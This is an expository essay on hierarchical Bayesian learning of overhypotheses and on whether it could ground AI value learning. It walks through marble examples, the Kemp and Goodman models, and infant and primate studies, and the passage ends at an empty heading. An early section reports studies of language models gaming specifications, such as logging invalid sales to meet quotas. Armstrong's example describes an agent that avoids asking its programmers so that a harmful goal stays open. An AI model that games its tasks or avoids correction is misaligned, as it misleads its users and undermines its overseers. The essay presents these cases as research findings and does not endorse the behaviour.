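# Whether hierarchical learning of learning rules can ground AI value acquisition

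## What does it mean to learn values by learning how to learn?

In value learning, an AI system, called a value learner, infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, judgements and feedback, instead of receiving a finished goal from its designers. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala describes the system's job as learning human values and then trying to act according to them. LessWrong's *value learning* entry traces the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 proposed a machine that considers many possible goals at once and weights each by its probability.

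In a more ambitious version, the system also learns how to learn. People appear to do something like this. Someone who has lived in several shared houses needs only a day or two in a new one to see how it runs, because they have already learned what sorts of rules houses have. Hierarchical Bayesian models, in which a higher level learns the starting assumptions of the level below it, explain how this is possible. It is harder to say whether an AI could acquire human values this way, with its designers specifying very little in advance.

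### Why not write the goal down?

Designers turn to value learning because written goals leave things out. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later conceded was flawed. He suggested training a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then building a powerful system to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. The system would score highest by making vast numbers of tiny, cheap animatronic figures. The goal does not specify size or moral worth, so the optimiser can push both to extremes. Patches do not help much, because if designers forbid one way of getting a high count, the system will look for the closest alternative.

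*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this complaint into a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the attributes compete for limited resources, and a machine maximises a goal that includes only some of them. One example is a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each amount at 5. Maximising only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1, and if the other two bottom out at zero, the total is about 14.1. As the machine optimises, the total first rises and then falls, so early results look good. The general theorem shows that if gains elsewhere cannot make up for a large enough loss in any one attribute,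 and the neglected attributes can fall far enough, maximising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level.

Language models do exploit such gaps, though how often depends a lot on the model and the test. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, set up eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not intend, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. Every frontier model they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the eight. In four pairs of open models, the version with reinforcement training for reasoning exploited the gaps 32% to 170% more often than the version without. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Those Claude models also completed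 more than 86% of the tasks, so a model can do well on these tasks without cheating.

### How a value learner draws a conclusion

A robot that tidies a family's home each evening must learn where the family likes things to go. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) addresses how a robot can work this out without detailed instructions, which would burden the user and need repeating for every new object or home. *EgoAsk* (2026) notes that some existing methods infer placement rules from a handful of examples and extend them to new objects.

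Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses. Either the family cares most about clear rooms, or it cares most that the children can pick up a game where they left it. The probabilities the assistant gives these before seeing any evidence are its prior. Let the prior favour clear rooms by three to one. On Monday the parents clear the dinner table but leave a half-built train track on the floor. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has a simple form for two hypotheses:

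odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true)

Suppose parents who care about the game would leave the track out on 60% of evenings, and parents who care about clear rooms would do so on 10%. Seeing the track left out is then six times as likely if the game matters most, so the odds in favour of the game rise from 1:3 to 2:1. On Tuesday a parent puts an unfinished painting on a low open shelf instead of in a drawer, which is twice as likely if the game matters most, so the odds rise to 4:1. Together, the two observations raise the assistant's probability that the game matters most from 25% to 80%.

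Much of that speed comes from the assistant's assumption that one of two hypotheses must be true. Those two made up its hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses it can ever come to believe. But the parents might leave things alone because a grandfather with a failing memory becomes distressed when rooms change. That explanation started at probability zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. If so, the assistant would still grow steadily more confident about the children's games, and might one evening move the grandfather's chair to make room for the track.

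The figures of 60% and 10% are a different kind of assumption. They belong to the feedback model, the assumed link between what people value and what they do, say or rate. If the parents are exhausted by eight o'clock and leave the track out 60% of the time whatever they care about, the ratio is one and Monday's evidence is worthless. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies one such link to demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and even switching it off. It treats each as a choice a person makes, often implicitly, in light of a reward function (a numerical statement of what the person wants). This gives designers a common way to interpret many kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the interpretation is right for a tired parent.

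### The ladder of specification

These ingredients make it possible to say, for any design, what the machine learns and what the designer has settled in advance.

If the assistant has a fixed goal, like "leave nothing on the floor", it learns only facts, such as where the cupboards are and which toys fit in which box. Nothing it learns changes the goal or corrects its omissions.

One rung up, the assistant learns the goal. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, gives the motive: people are bad at writing down a specification free of damaging errors, while machine learning is good at picking a correct hypothesis out of a vast space when it has data. Prior, hypothesis space and feedback model all stay fixed here. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes out a learner of this type, and his formula shows where they enter. The agent chooses the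 action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w)

Here w ranges over ways the world might be, e is the evidence so far, u ranges over candidate goals, and C(u) means that u is the correct one. The agent can learn from evidence which world it is in, but the designer has to supply the last term, which connects the state of the world to which goal is correct.

A reader pressed this point in the comments on Shah's essay, objecting that an instruction to "learn it from the data" is far from simple. Somebody must still specify what counts as the human, how to treat a person's inconsistencies and how to interpret behaviour that many different goals would explain. Shah largely agreed. Another commenter suggested trusting people only when they describe how they want their lives to go, and Shah answered that this would also hard-code an assumption about people that could be false.

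Learning a goal once and then freezing it has the same problem as writing the goal by hand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed, outcome-based objective produces catastrophe unless the objective contains impractically many bits of information about what the designer wants. The result holds whether the designer writes the objective by hand or fits it to human choices. However, it covers only fixed objectives. In a separate model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a person who can keep revising the machine's goal as the work proceeds may end up better off.

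At the next level, the assistant learns how to learn goals. Suppose it has served 200 families, each of which eventually explained what it cared about. The children's games mattered most in 120 homes and clear rooms in 80, so the assistant replaces its designer's prior odds of 1:3 for games over clear rooms with 3:2. It has also seen that tidy-minded parents leave toys out on 40% of evenings, not the 10% its feedback model assumed, so it corrects the model. It may also learn a broader regularity, such as that a single concern explains most of what a household does in every room. Psychologists call this sort of general belief an overhypothesis, and their stock example is "each bag holds marbles of one colour". Meta-learning means using experience of many tasks to improve the prior or the learning rule for new ones.

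The assistant no longer depends on the designer's original guesses, but it still depends on other assumptions. It needs a prior over the possible priors and feedback models, and a limit on which of these it can consider. It must assume that a new family resembles the earlier ones. It has also taken the explanations of 200 families as true, which amounts to another feedback model, this one of what people say when asked to explain themselves. A further level of learning could estimate how far to trust such explanations, perhaps from cases where families later retracted them, but it would need a way to distinguish a genuine correction from a change of mood.

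Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) sets out this sequence. "Each time we push the problem back, we seem to gain something", he writes, but a new specification problem appears one level up. He thinks the gain is real because people can give useful though imperfect feedback at every level. His later essay, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, adds that designers usually mean only that good things lie roughly in some direction, but a fixed objective commits the machine to an exact claim. Making a level learnable lets people correct that overstatement. Demski accepts that every design makes some assumptions, and he proposes combining the levels into one learner.

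### Three senses of acquiring a value

"Acquiring human values" can mean learning what people value, coming to be motivated by it, or being justified in the result. A design might achieve any one of these without the others, so the claim that hierarchical learning "grounds" value acquisition means something different in each case.

Learning what people value means forming accurate beliefs about what they care about. For hierarchical learning to ground this, its fixed assumptions and the evidence a machine could realistically obtain would have to lead to those beliefs without the designer having built in the answer. There is also dispute about what human values consist of. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss much of the content of human values and that a single utility scale may ignore values that people cannot trade against each other. If so, a learner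 whose hypothesis space contains only utility functions excludes part of what people value from the start.

A learner can understand a value without being moved by it. As Soares points out, people know that natural selection shaped sexual pleasure for reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. A machine could likewise understand its designers perfectly and remain indifferent. Another difficulty, peculiar to values, is that the learner already has some while it is learning others. Armstrong illustrates this with an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which goal is right. Suppose it judges its future acts by its present, divided values. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5 by those values, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an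 average of 1. If it does not ask, it causes the deaths and scores 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. Judging future acts by the values it will then hold removes this error, but the agent still avoids asking if it can already predict that the answer will be "cake". Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action available to the agent can shift, on average, the probability it gives to any goal, even conditional on any particular fact.

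Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, asks whether a final value, one held for its own sake, can be learned at all. Learning means correction against a standard, and that standard then looks like the real final value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine that must realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. As the machine gathers clues, its beliefs about what the envelope describes change, but its goal of realising those values stays the same. Petersen counts this as learning because people do the same when they give a vague aim like happiness a definite content, and he suggests overall coherence among beliefs and aims as the standard for correction. To ground motivation, hierarchical learning would therefore need a top level that already ties action to whatever the lower levels discover.

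Justification concerns whether the values are good to have. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, separate the normative problem of which values AI systems should have from the technical problem of making them act on a given set. The household assistant might correctly learn that the family values having one daughter do all the chores. Grounding those values in this sense would require a reason to endorse them beyond the fact that the assistant learned them accurately.

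### Two rival answers

On one view, extra levels in the hierarchy reduce what designers must assume, because the rule for learning human values may be short even if the values themselves are enormously complicated. Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, draws this distinction. It finds no strong reason to think that a rule for identifying limited tasks must be complex in absolute terms, but adds that nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory one. On this view, designers could set something broad and simple at the top level and leave the detail to evidence from many people and situations.

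The opposing view is that adding levels only moves the assumptions to a higher level. Each new level has its own prior, hypothesis space and assumed link to the evidence, and lower levels cannot recover a possibility that the top level rules out. Specifying how to learn values would then require the same knowledge of human beings as specifying the values themselves, in a more abstract form that is harder to check.

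## How can an abstract rule be learned before the facts under it?

If a short rule at the top of a hierarchy is to replace a long list of values, the learner has to acquire that rule early, while it knows little about any one person. It seems more natural for a child to get to know rabbits and cars before forming the broader ideas of an animal and a vehicle, and many developmental psychologists since Piaget have thought that children learn in that order. But *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) cites Mandler and McDonough, who argue that infants form the broad categories first. The paper's own mathematical account allows either order, depending on the evidence the learner gets.

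### Goodman's bags of marbles

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who published it in 1955. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from another bag in the stack. One marble is normally poor evidence about a whole bag, but here it seems reasonable to conclude that all the marbles in the new bag are black, because the earlier bags support the overhypothesis that each bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour.

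Goodman coined the term "overhypothesis", but Kemp and colleagues use it more loosely, for any abstract knowledge that determines which hypotheses a learner considers one level down. In this case, the overhypothesis allows the new bag to be all black, all white or all green, and rules out any mixture.

The emptied bags also fit a narrower belief, that every bag is either all black or all white. Someone who draws a green marble from a new bag will expect more green marbles if they have learned that each bag is uniform in colour, but will have no basis for predicting the next marble if they have learned only that bags are black or white. Children seem to form the broader kind of belief. A child who hears one horse neigh will conclude that horses in general neigh, even if the child has never heard any animal neigh before. Similarly, a household assistant might learn that every family cares most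 about either clear rooms or the children's games, or that every family has some one thing it cares about most. Only the broader belief helps with a family that cares most about a confused grandfather.

### Where the confidence comes from

Suppose a learner considers two rules equally likely. Under the one-colour rule, every bag holds marbles of a single colour, and black bags are as common as white ones. Under the half-and-half rule, every bag holds black and white marbles in equal numbers. The learner draws a marble from a bag, puts it back, shakes the bag and draws again.

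Suppose both marbles are black. Under the one-colour rule, this happens whenever the bag holds only black marbles, so its probability is 1/2. Under the half-and-half rule, each draw is like a coin toss, so the probability of two blacks is 1/4. A matching pair of either colour therefore doubles the odds in favour of the one-colour rule. If ten bags each yield a matching pair, the odds double ten times and reach 1,024 to 1. A single mismatched pair would refute the one-colour rule.

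The learner has still seen only two marbles from each bag. Those two marbles alone would give it odds of just 2 to 1 that the bag was uniform, but all ten bags provide evidence about the rule.

Now the learner opens an eleventh bag and draws one black marble. A first draw comes up black half the time under either rule, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1. The next marble will be black if the one-colour rule is true, and will be black half the time if the half-and-half rule is true. Weighting these by the odds gives a 99.95% probability that the next marble is black. A learner that started with this bag, with the two rules at even odds, would put the probability at 75%. Just before the first draw from the eleventh bag, the experienced learner was already almost sure that the bag held only one colour, but had no idea which.

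This example is too easy because, under both rules, all bags are of the same kind. Twenty black marbles from a single bag would favour the one-colour rule even more strongly, by 524,288 to 1. Suppose the learner also considers a third rule, that half the bags hold one colour each and half are mixed. Ten matching pairs from ten bags favour the one-colour rule over this third rule by about 18 to 1. Twenty black marbles from one bag favour it by only 2 to 1, because they show little more than that this bag holds one colour. A learner who considers that bags may differ in kind therefore has to sample many of them.

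### The full model

A hierarchical Bayesian model applies the same reasoning to every possible colour mix and every degree of uniformity. Kemp and colleagues' model for the marbles has three levels of knowledge above the data.

| Symbol | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| y | The marbles drawn from one bag, such as four black and one white | Observation |
| θ | The true colour mix of that bag, such as 60% black | The learner infers it from y, α and β |
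| α and β | The whole stack: β is the average colour mix, and α is how closely each bag follows that average | The learner infers them from all the bags together |
| λ | What the learner expects α to be before it sees any marbles | The designer fixes it |

In statistical notation, for bag i:

α ~ Exponential with mean λ
β ~ Dirichlet(1)
θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ)
yᵢ ~ Multinomial(θᵢ)

These lines, read from top to bottom, describe how the data could have arisen. The stack has some α and β, and each bag gets its own mix θ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of assigning probabilities to mixtures. The marbles are then independent random draws from that mix. When α is small, nearly every bag is close to a single colour, and β gives the share of bags of each colour. When α is large, every bag looks much like the average. The learner reasons in the opposite direction, applying Bayes' rule to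 the counts to get probabilities for α, β and every θ at once. Kemp and colleagues set λ to 1, expressing a weak expectation of uniform bags, and report that changing it makes little difference to the general pattern of results.

For two colours the model implies a simple formula. After b black and w white marbles from a bag, and for given values of α and β,

probability that the next marble is black = (α × β_black + b) ÷ (α + b + w)

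α works like a number of imaginary marbles, mixed in the average proportions, that the learner counts along with the real ones. Suppose half of all marbles are black. With α at 0.1, one black marble from a new bag raises the probability that the next is black from 50% to 95%. With α at 1, it rises to 75%. If instead a quarter of all marbles are black and α is 20, one black marble raises the probability only from 25% to 29%, and it takes eleven black marbles in a row to raise it above 50%.

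People make the same distinction between features that generalise from one case and features that do not. In a 1983 experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe on a Pacific island, a man who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned but estimated that far fewer were obese. When asked why, they often said that people within a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

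Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Skin colour was uniform within each tribe, while obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. When the model was then given one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, its expected share of brown-skinned members was 99%, but it needed many more observations to predict that most members were obese. The researchers then froze α and β at their average values under the prior, so that the model could still learn about each tribe, but the 400 people in the earlier data could not affect its predictions about a new one. The expected share of brown-skinned members fell to 75%, as the formula gives for an α of 1, and the frozen model made the same prediction for obesity as for skin colour.

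### Two marbles from each of many bags

The model also implies a specific way to teach a general rule. Kemp and colleagues simulated a learner that sees 64 marbles, half black and half white, drawn from bags that each held only one colour. They varied only the number of bags.

With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the learner became fairly certain about those two bags but could not conclude much about bags in general. The most effective arrangement was two marbles from each of 32 bags, which left the learner knowing less about any single bag but gave it strong evidence that bags are uniform. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity.

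The formula shows why. Before any marble is drawn from a bag, b and w are both zero, so α cancels and the probability of black is β. The first marble is therefore equally likely to be black whether bags are uniform or thoroughly mixed. A learner can detect uniformity only by seeing whether a second marble matches the first, so it needs at least two from each bag. After two, another marble is usually more useful if it goes toward sampling a new bag.

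Seeing one marble per bag teaches a learner the average colour mix. *Hierarchical models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, demonstrates this with one marble from each of twelve bags, all holding red and blue marbles in a ratio of two to one. The learner's error about the general mix shrinks faster than its error about the first bag, and its estimate for the first bag keeps improving even though no more marbles are drawn from it. When all the marbles come from a single bag instead, the learner learns that bag's mix quickly and the general mix slowly. Rules about what is typical and how much cases vary therefore need different evidence. An assistant that spends one evening in each of a thousand homes could learn how often families leave toys on the floor, but not whether each family is consistent from one evening to the next.

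In one simulation by Kemp and colleagues, the learner remains more certain of the general rule than of the particular facts. It draws two marbles from each of 32 bags and gets 22 mixed pairs, five black pairs and five white pairs. It can then be fairly confident that, across the whole stack of bags, mixed bags are common and the two colours are about equally frequent. It remains unsure about the mix in any particular bag, because two marbles cannot distinguish a bag that is 40% black from one that is 60% black. A theory that children must learn particular facts before generalising from them does not allow for this outcome.

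The designer still has to supply the top-level prior and the links between levels, but the prior can be simple. Kemp and colleagues point out that a model without the α and β level could make exactly the same predictions if it had the right joint prior over all the bags. That prior would be extremely complicated to write out directly, because the contents of each bag would have to affect expectations about every other bag. The hierarchical model produces it indirectly from two simple priors, one on α and one on β.

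### Learning what a cause is

In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) tested the same idea on the general notion of a cause, which is far more abstract than the uniformity of marbles. (This is Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist, not the philosopher behind the marble example.) Many psychologists had assumed that people are born with this notion, partly because infants seem to need it before they can learn what causes what.

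The theory to be learned concerns interventions, which are changes that come from outside a system, as when someone flips a switch to see which lamp lights up. Its two main laws are that nothing else in the system affects an intervention, and that each intervention directly affects at most one other thing. Goodman and colleagues wrote these laws in a small logical language and added nine others. Some of the nine were reasonable but wrong for causal relations, such as that every two variables are directly linked, and one was that nothing affects anything. They combined up to five laws at a time and dropped the combinations that no system could satisfy, which left 691 candidate theories. The learner began by giving each theory the same probability.

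The level below the theories consisted of 50 separate causal systems, each with four variables. Four variables can be connected in 543 ways without forming a loop, and the learner had to work out which of these structures each system had. Its only evidence was two perceptible features of the variables and a series of trials showing which variables were on or off together. One feature always marked the interventions and the other was irrelevant, but the learner did not know which was which.

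In most of the 100 runs, the learner identified the correct theory with fewer than 30 trials per system, before it had worked out most of the individual structures. By about 60 trials per system, it found structures as well as a learner that started with the correct theory. Goodman and colleagues named this effect the blessing of abstraction, in contrast to the "curse of dimensionality", the statistical term for how additional unknowns usually make a problem harder. Here the learner had an additional unknown, the theory, but learned the structures faster than a learner with no theory.

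There were more theories to choose from than structures, and the prior did not favor any theory, so the theory does not seem to have been an easier target. Goodman and colleagues attribute the speed at which it was learned to the breadth of the evidence, since every system bears on the theory while a system's structure depends mainly on its own trials. To check this, they kept the total number of trials the same and varied the number of systems. With only five systems, the learner took very long to find the theory, however many trials it had in each. With 500, it was quick overall and caught up with the other arrangements after just three trials per system.

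The learner also depended heavily on the perceptible features. When neither feature marked interventions, it learned the laws about them extremely slowly. But even two poor features, each picking out a different quarter of the interventions, worked nearly as well as one that picked out all of them. Goodman and colleagues suggest that for infants, such features could be a feeling of having done something oneself, or an ability to detect when another agent has acted.

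They call this position "minimal nativism". On this view, people are born with a rich general language for framing theories, a powerful way of learning in it, and some crude perceptual detectors, but not with the concept of a cause. They warn that if a learner can acquire abstract knowledge this quickly, a psychologist who finds such knowledge in very young children may wrongly conclude that it is innate. For designers of a value learner, the simulation suggests that a few unreliable cues might help more than an elaborate built-in theory. Such cues might include signs that a person is acting deliberately and not from exhaustion, though the simulation did not test this.

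These results describe an ideal learner that considered every theory and every structure, which is practical only for very small problems. The researchers also generated its data from a theory that was already on its list. Goodman and colleagues raise this point and reply that the interesting finding is how fast and in what order the learner learns, not that it succeeds. They had not yet studied how noisy evidence would interact with breadth. Real people are not ideal learners, and Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) acknowledge in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that much research shows people struggling to revise probabilities correctly even in simple settings. They answer that this research tests numerical accuracy within a known model, which is a different ability from finding out which things are connected at all.

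### When the cases differ too much

*On the blessing of abstraction* (Gershman, 2017) explains the effect by effective sample size. The higher level combines evidence from many particular cases, but this helps only if the cases lie fairly close to what the general rule describes. If they are widely scattered, the higher level has hardly more effective evidence than the lower one. The lower level also has an advantage because data bear more directly on particular facts. In the marble example, fewer random steps separate a marble from its own bag than from the stack as a whole. In an experiment, Gershman varied how scattered the cases were and produced both fast and slow learning of the abstract knowledge within the same type of task.

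*Actively learning to learn causal relationships* (2022) similarly found in experiments that people readily carry overhypotheses from one causal problem to the next when the problems are abstractly similar.

A simple calculation shows how scatter removes the advantage. Suppose the household assistant wants to know how many toys each family is happy to leave on the floor at night. It watches ten families for two evenings each. The count in any one home varies from evening to evening with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of two toys. Call the spread between families s, the spread between evenings e, the number of families n and the number of evenings m. With bell-shaped variation and known spreads, the squared errors are

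for one family, from its own evenings: e² ÷ m
for the average of all families: (s² + e² ÷ m) ÷ n

The table gives the typical errors, measured in toys, when families are very similar and when they are very different. The last column combines a family's own evenings with what the assistant has learned from the other nine families.

| Spread between families | Error about the average | Error about one family, from its own evenings | Error about one family, using all ten |
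|---|---|---|---|
| 1 toy | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 toys | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When families are alike, the average improves the assistant's estimate for each home, because the assistant can estimate the average more accurately than any single home. When families differ widely, its estimate of the average is less accurate than its estimate for each home, and the other nine homes barely help.

More data solves only part of this problem. With 200 families, the assistant could estimate the average to within about half a toy even in the scattered case, but that general fact would still be of little use in the next home because families vary so widely around the average. If people's values vary this much, a learner can know exactly what people value on average and still have to start nearly from scratch with each person.

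Close agreement among families also makes the assistant slower to learn what an unusual family wants. When families typically differ by only one toy, the assistant should give a family's own two evenings a weight of one third and the general average a weight of two thirds. If a family leaves out six toys more than average on both evenings, the assistant's estimate will be only two toys above average. This weighting is right across all families, because most extreme counts in such a population are accidents. But if a family really does want those six toys left out, the assistant will spend more evenings tidying up things they wanted left alone.

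The marbles suggest that scatter is not always harmful. Each bag in Goodman's stack is entirely black or entirely white, so the bags vary widely and their average, half black and half white, describes none of them. Yet a learner can become almost certain that every bag holds a single colour, and can then predict the rest of a new bag from one marble. People might be similar. Two households could want quite different things and still each be organised around one main concern. An assistant that had learned this from earlier homes could then infer a great deal about a new one from a single clear observation.

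The same condition applies one level up. If some households have a single concern, others have a dozen that compete, and others have concerns that change from month to month, then the form of their values varies widely too, and the learner again learns little from one observation. A hierarchical learner could therefore still learn a general rule about how people hold their values when they disagree about what matters, provided they hold those values in similar ways.

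Kemp and colleagues offer a partial remedy in a second version of their model, which can sort cases into kinds and learn a separate α and β for each. They gave it two categories of solid objects and two of non-solid substances, with two examples of each category. It found the two kinds without being told how many to look for, then matched a new solid item to others by shape and a new non-solid item by material. A value learner could similarly look for groups of people with similar values and regain the advantage of pooling within each group. However, it would have fewer people to learn from in each group and would have to place a newcomer in the right one. In the simulation, the learner could see whether an item was solid. Age, religion and nationality are about as easy to observe in people, but sorting by them would help only to the extent that people's values differ by age, religion or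 nationality.

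## How fast do children and adults learn abstract rules?

Unlike the learners in those simulations, animals and people don't weigh every hypothesis, and they lose interest. In 1949 Harry Harlow published a study of how macaques learn to learn. The monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always marked the well that held food. After six trials he replaced both objects but kept the rule, so a monkey that had grasped it needed only one trial with each new pair. If its first choice won food, it should stick with that object, and if not, it should switch. The macaques took hundreds of trials to reach this level. Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* that Harlow also tested preschool children, who did about as well on a similar task in far less time.

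### Infants

Infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect. Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, used this tendency to test nine-month-olds on a version of Goodman's marbles example. An experimenter closed her eyes, drew four objects from a box, such as four balls of different colours, and put them in a clear tray. She then drew four cubes from a second box and four pyramids from a third. From a fourth box she drew an object of a new shape, such as a red star, followed by either another star or a ball. The 24 infants looked at the mismatched pair for an average of 14.3 seconds and at the matched pair for 11.3 seconds.

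Infants who simply like variety would do the same. To rule this out, Dewar and Xu showed another 24 infants the same final displays, but the experimenter took the odd ball from the first box, which had already yielded balls. Neither outcome now broke the rule that each box holds one shape, and these infants looked at both for about the same time. In a second experiment, with 40 infants, each box held one colour and many shapes. The infants again looked longer at a pair that broke the rule.

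Infants might also expect any two objects from one box to match, whatever the other boxes held. In a third experiment, 24 infants saw draws from the fourth box only. With shapes, they tended to look longer at the matching pair, the reverse of the first result. With colours, they looked equally long at both outcomes, but this result did not differ reliably from that of the second experiment. The evidence that infants learned the rule from the first three boxes is therefore stronger for shape than for colour.

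Poli and colleagues studied a rule about when evidence is worth having. They analysed data from 73 eight-month-olds who watched up to 16 sequences of 15 trials. On each trial, a shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four surrounding places. In each sequence, the shape appeared in one of these places more often than the others, on 60%, 80% or 100% of trials. When an infant looked away for one second, the sequence ended and the next one began.

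The early trials of such a sequence are the most useful. Suppose a learner starts by counting one imaginary appearance in each of the four places, then adds the real ones to the count. The first real appearance raises the probability of that place from 25% to 40%. After nine appearances in the same place the probability is 77%, and a tenth raises it only to 79%. Poli and colleagues measured information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much a set of probabilities has changed. By that measure, the first appearance provides about 70 times as much information as the tenth.

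An infant who worked this out could give more weight to early trials, less to late ones, or both. The researchers estimated these weights from how long infants looked, how quickly their eyes moved to the shape and when they looked away. Over the sequences, infants gave less and less weight to late trials but did not give more to early ones. Their eyes also reached the favoured place sooner in later sequences. The infants watched seven sequences on average, so the change took only minutes.

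This is learning to learn in a strict sense, because the infants changed how they used evidence. The analysis allowed for general fatigue, but every infant saw the sequences in the same order, beginning with a fully predictable one, and the useful trials always came first. The study did not test whether infants would learn to wait if the useful trials came in the middle.

Noticing an abstract pattern does not always affect the learning of particulars. Wu, Qian and Aslin (2019), in *No Evidence That Abstract Structure Learning Disrupts Novel-Event Learning*, showed four kinds of short film to 32 infants of about nine months. Half the infants saw three kinds shuffled together and then a long run of the fourth, and the other half saw each kind in its own run. The infants learned how the films were arranged and noticed when a detail such as an object's colour changed. The researchers had predicted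 that a sudden change of arrangement would make details harder to learn, but found no sign of this. With 16 infants in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

### Toddlers learning names

By the age of three, children who hear a name for an unfamiliar object apply it to other objects of the same shape. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested whether children acquire this habit by learning names. They recruited 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to have the habit, and trained half of them once a week for seven weeks. These children learned four made-up names, such as "wif" and "zup", each for two objects that had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. Partway through each five-minute play period, the experimenter brought out an object of another shape, said it was not a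 wif, and put it away.

In the eighth week, the experimenter held up a trained object, named it and asked the child to find another. The child chose among three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Trained children chose the matching shape 88% of the time, and untrained children 36%, close to the 33% expected by chance. The following week, both the objects and the names were new. Trained children still chose by shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for untrained children.

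The training also seemed to affect the words children learned at home. According to their parents, trained children added an average of 41 object names to a vocabulary of about 16 over eight weeks, while untrained children added 14. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

Parents who had watched the training might have started teaching names at home. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 24 children in three groups, each with six weekly sessions. One group repeated the original training. Another heard names for pairs that shared a colour or a texture, so no single feature worked for all four names. The third group played with the same-shape pairs but heard no names, only remarks like "here is one, here is another".

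| Training | Followed the trained feature, with new objects of the trained kinds | Chose by shape, with new kinds and new names |
|---|---|---|
| Same shape, with names | 66% | 65% |
| Same colour or same texture, with names | 67% | 34% |
| Same shape, no names | 62% | 32% |

All three groups learned about the particular kinds they had played with, but only the first went on to learn the general rule. The first group was also the only one whose vocabulary of object names grew faster. Parents in the second group had watched much the same naming sessions, so extra teaching at home is unlikely to explain the difference.

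The percentages are rough because each group had only eight children. Smith and colleagues also note that their categories followed shape perfectly, unlike real ones, and that this may have sped up the learning. The benefit at home depended on the fact that most object names young children learn refer to things of similar shape. The researchers expect that children could learn a different rule just as well in the laboratory, but it would not have helped them with English nouns.

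### Preschoolers and capuchins

Looking times and parents' reports are indirect measures. In *Evidence for abstract representations in children but not capuchin monkeys*, Felsche, Stevens and colleagues (2023) tested 80 children aged four and five, who had to act on a rule to collect stickers, and 11 capuchins, which had to do the same to collect food.

The children preferred animal stickers to plain shapes, and long strips of stickers to short ones. An experimenter drew four strips from each of three boxes. For half the children, each box held one type of sticker in strips of various lengths. For the other half, each box held strips of one length but various types. She then drew a single animal sticker from a new box and a long strip of plain shapes from another. She drew one more strip from each new box, hid one in each hand and let the child choose a hand. A child who had learned that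 each box holds one type should choose the strip from the box the animal came from, and a child who had learned that each box holds one length should choose the strip from the box the long strip came from.

Both groups of children saw the same final evidence. Those who had earlier seen boxes of one type chose the animal box 71% of the time, and those who had seen boxes of one length chose it 45% of the time. The difference shows that the earlier boxes affected their choices. But 45% is not reliably different from chance, so only the rule about type clearly guided the children. The capuchins chose the equivalent container 52% and 51% of the time, and most of them habitually chose one side.

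Felsche and colleagues adapted the hierarchical model of the marbles, gave it each species' preferences and worked out its predictions beforehand. The model fitted the children's choices better than either random choice or a version that could learn about single boxes but not about boxes in general. Random choice was the best fit for the capuchins.

A second experiment, which did not require a general rule, complicates the children's result. In it, 47 other children chose directly between two boxes they had already seen sampled. They chose well when one box gave animals and the other plain shapes (74%), but not when one gave long strips and the other short ones (55%). Across both tasks, random choice now fit the children's choices slightly better than the model did. Their trouble with length therefore did not come from the abstract step. The children may have cared less about length, or may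 have already learned from toy shelves and grocery stores that people sort things by type.

The capuchins failed this simpler task too, so their failure in the first experiment may show either that they cannot form general rules or that they could not follow the procedure. Felsche and colleagues also cite a study in which capuchins had to match pairs of objects by whether the two were the same or different. Only one of five monkeys succeeded, after more than 20,000 trials.

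### When experience slows learning

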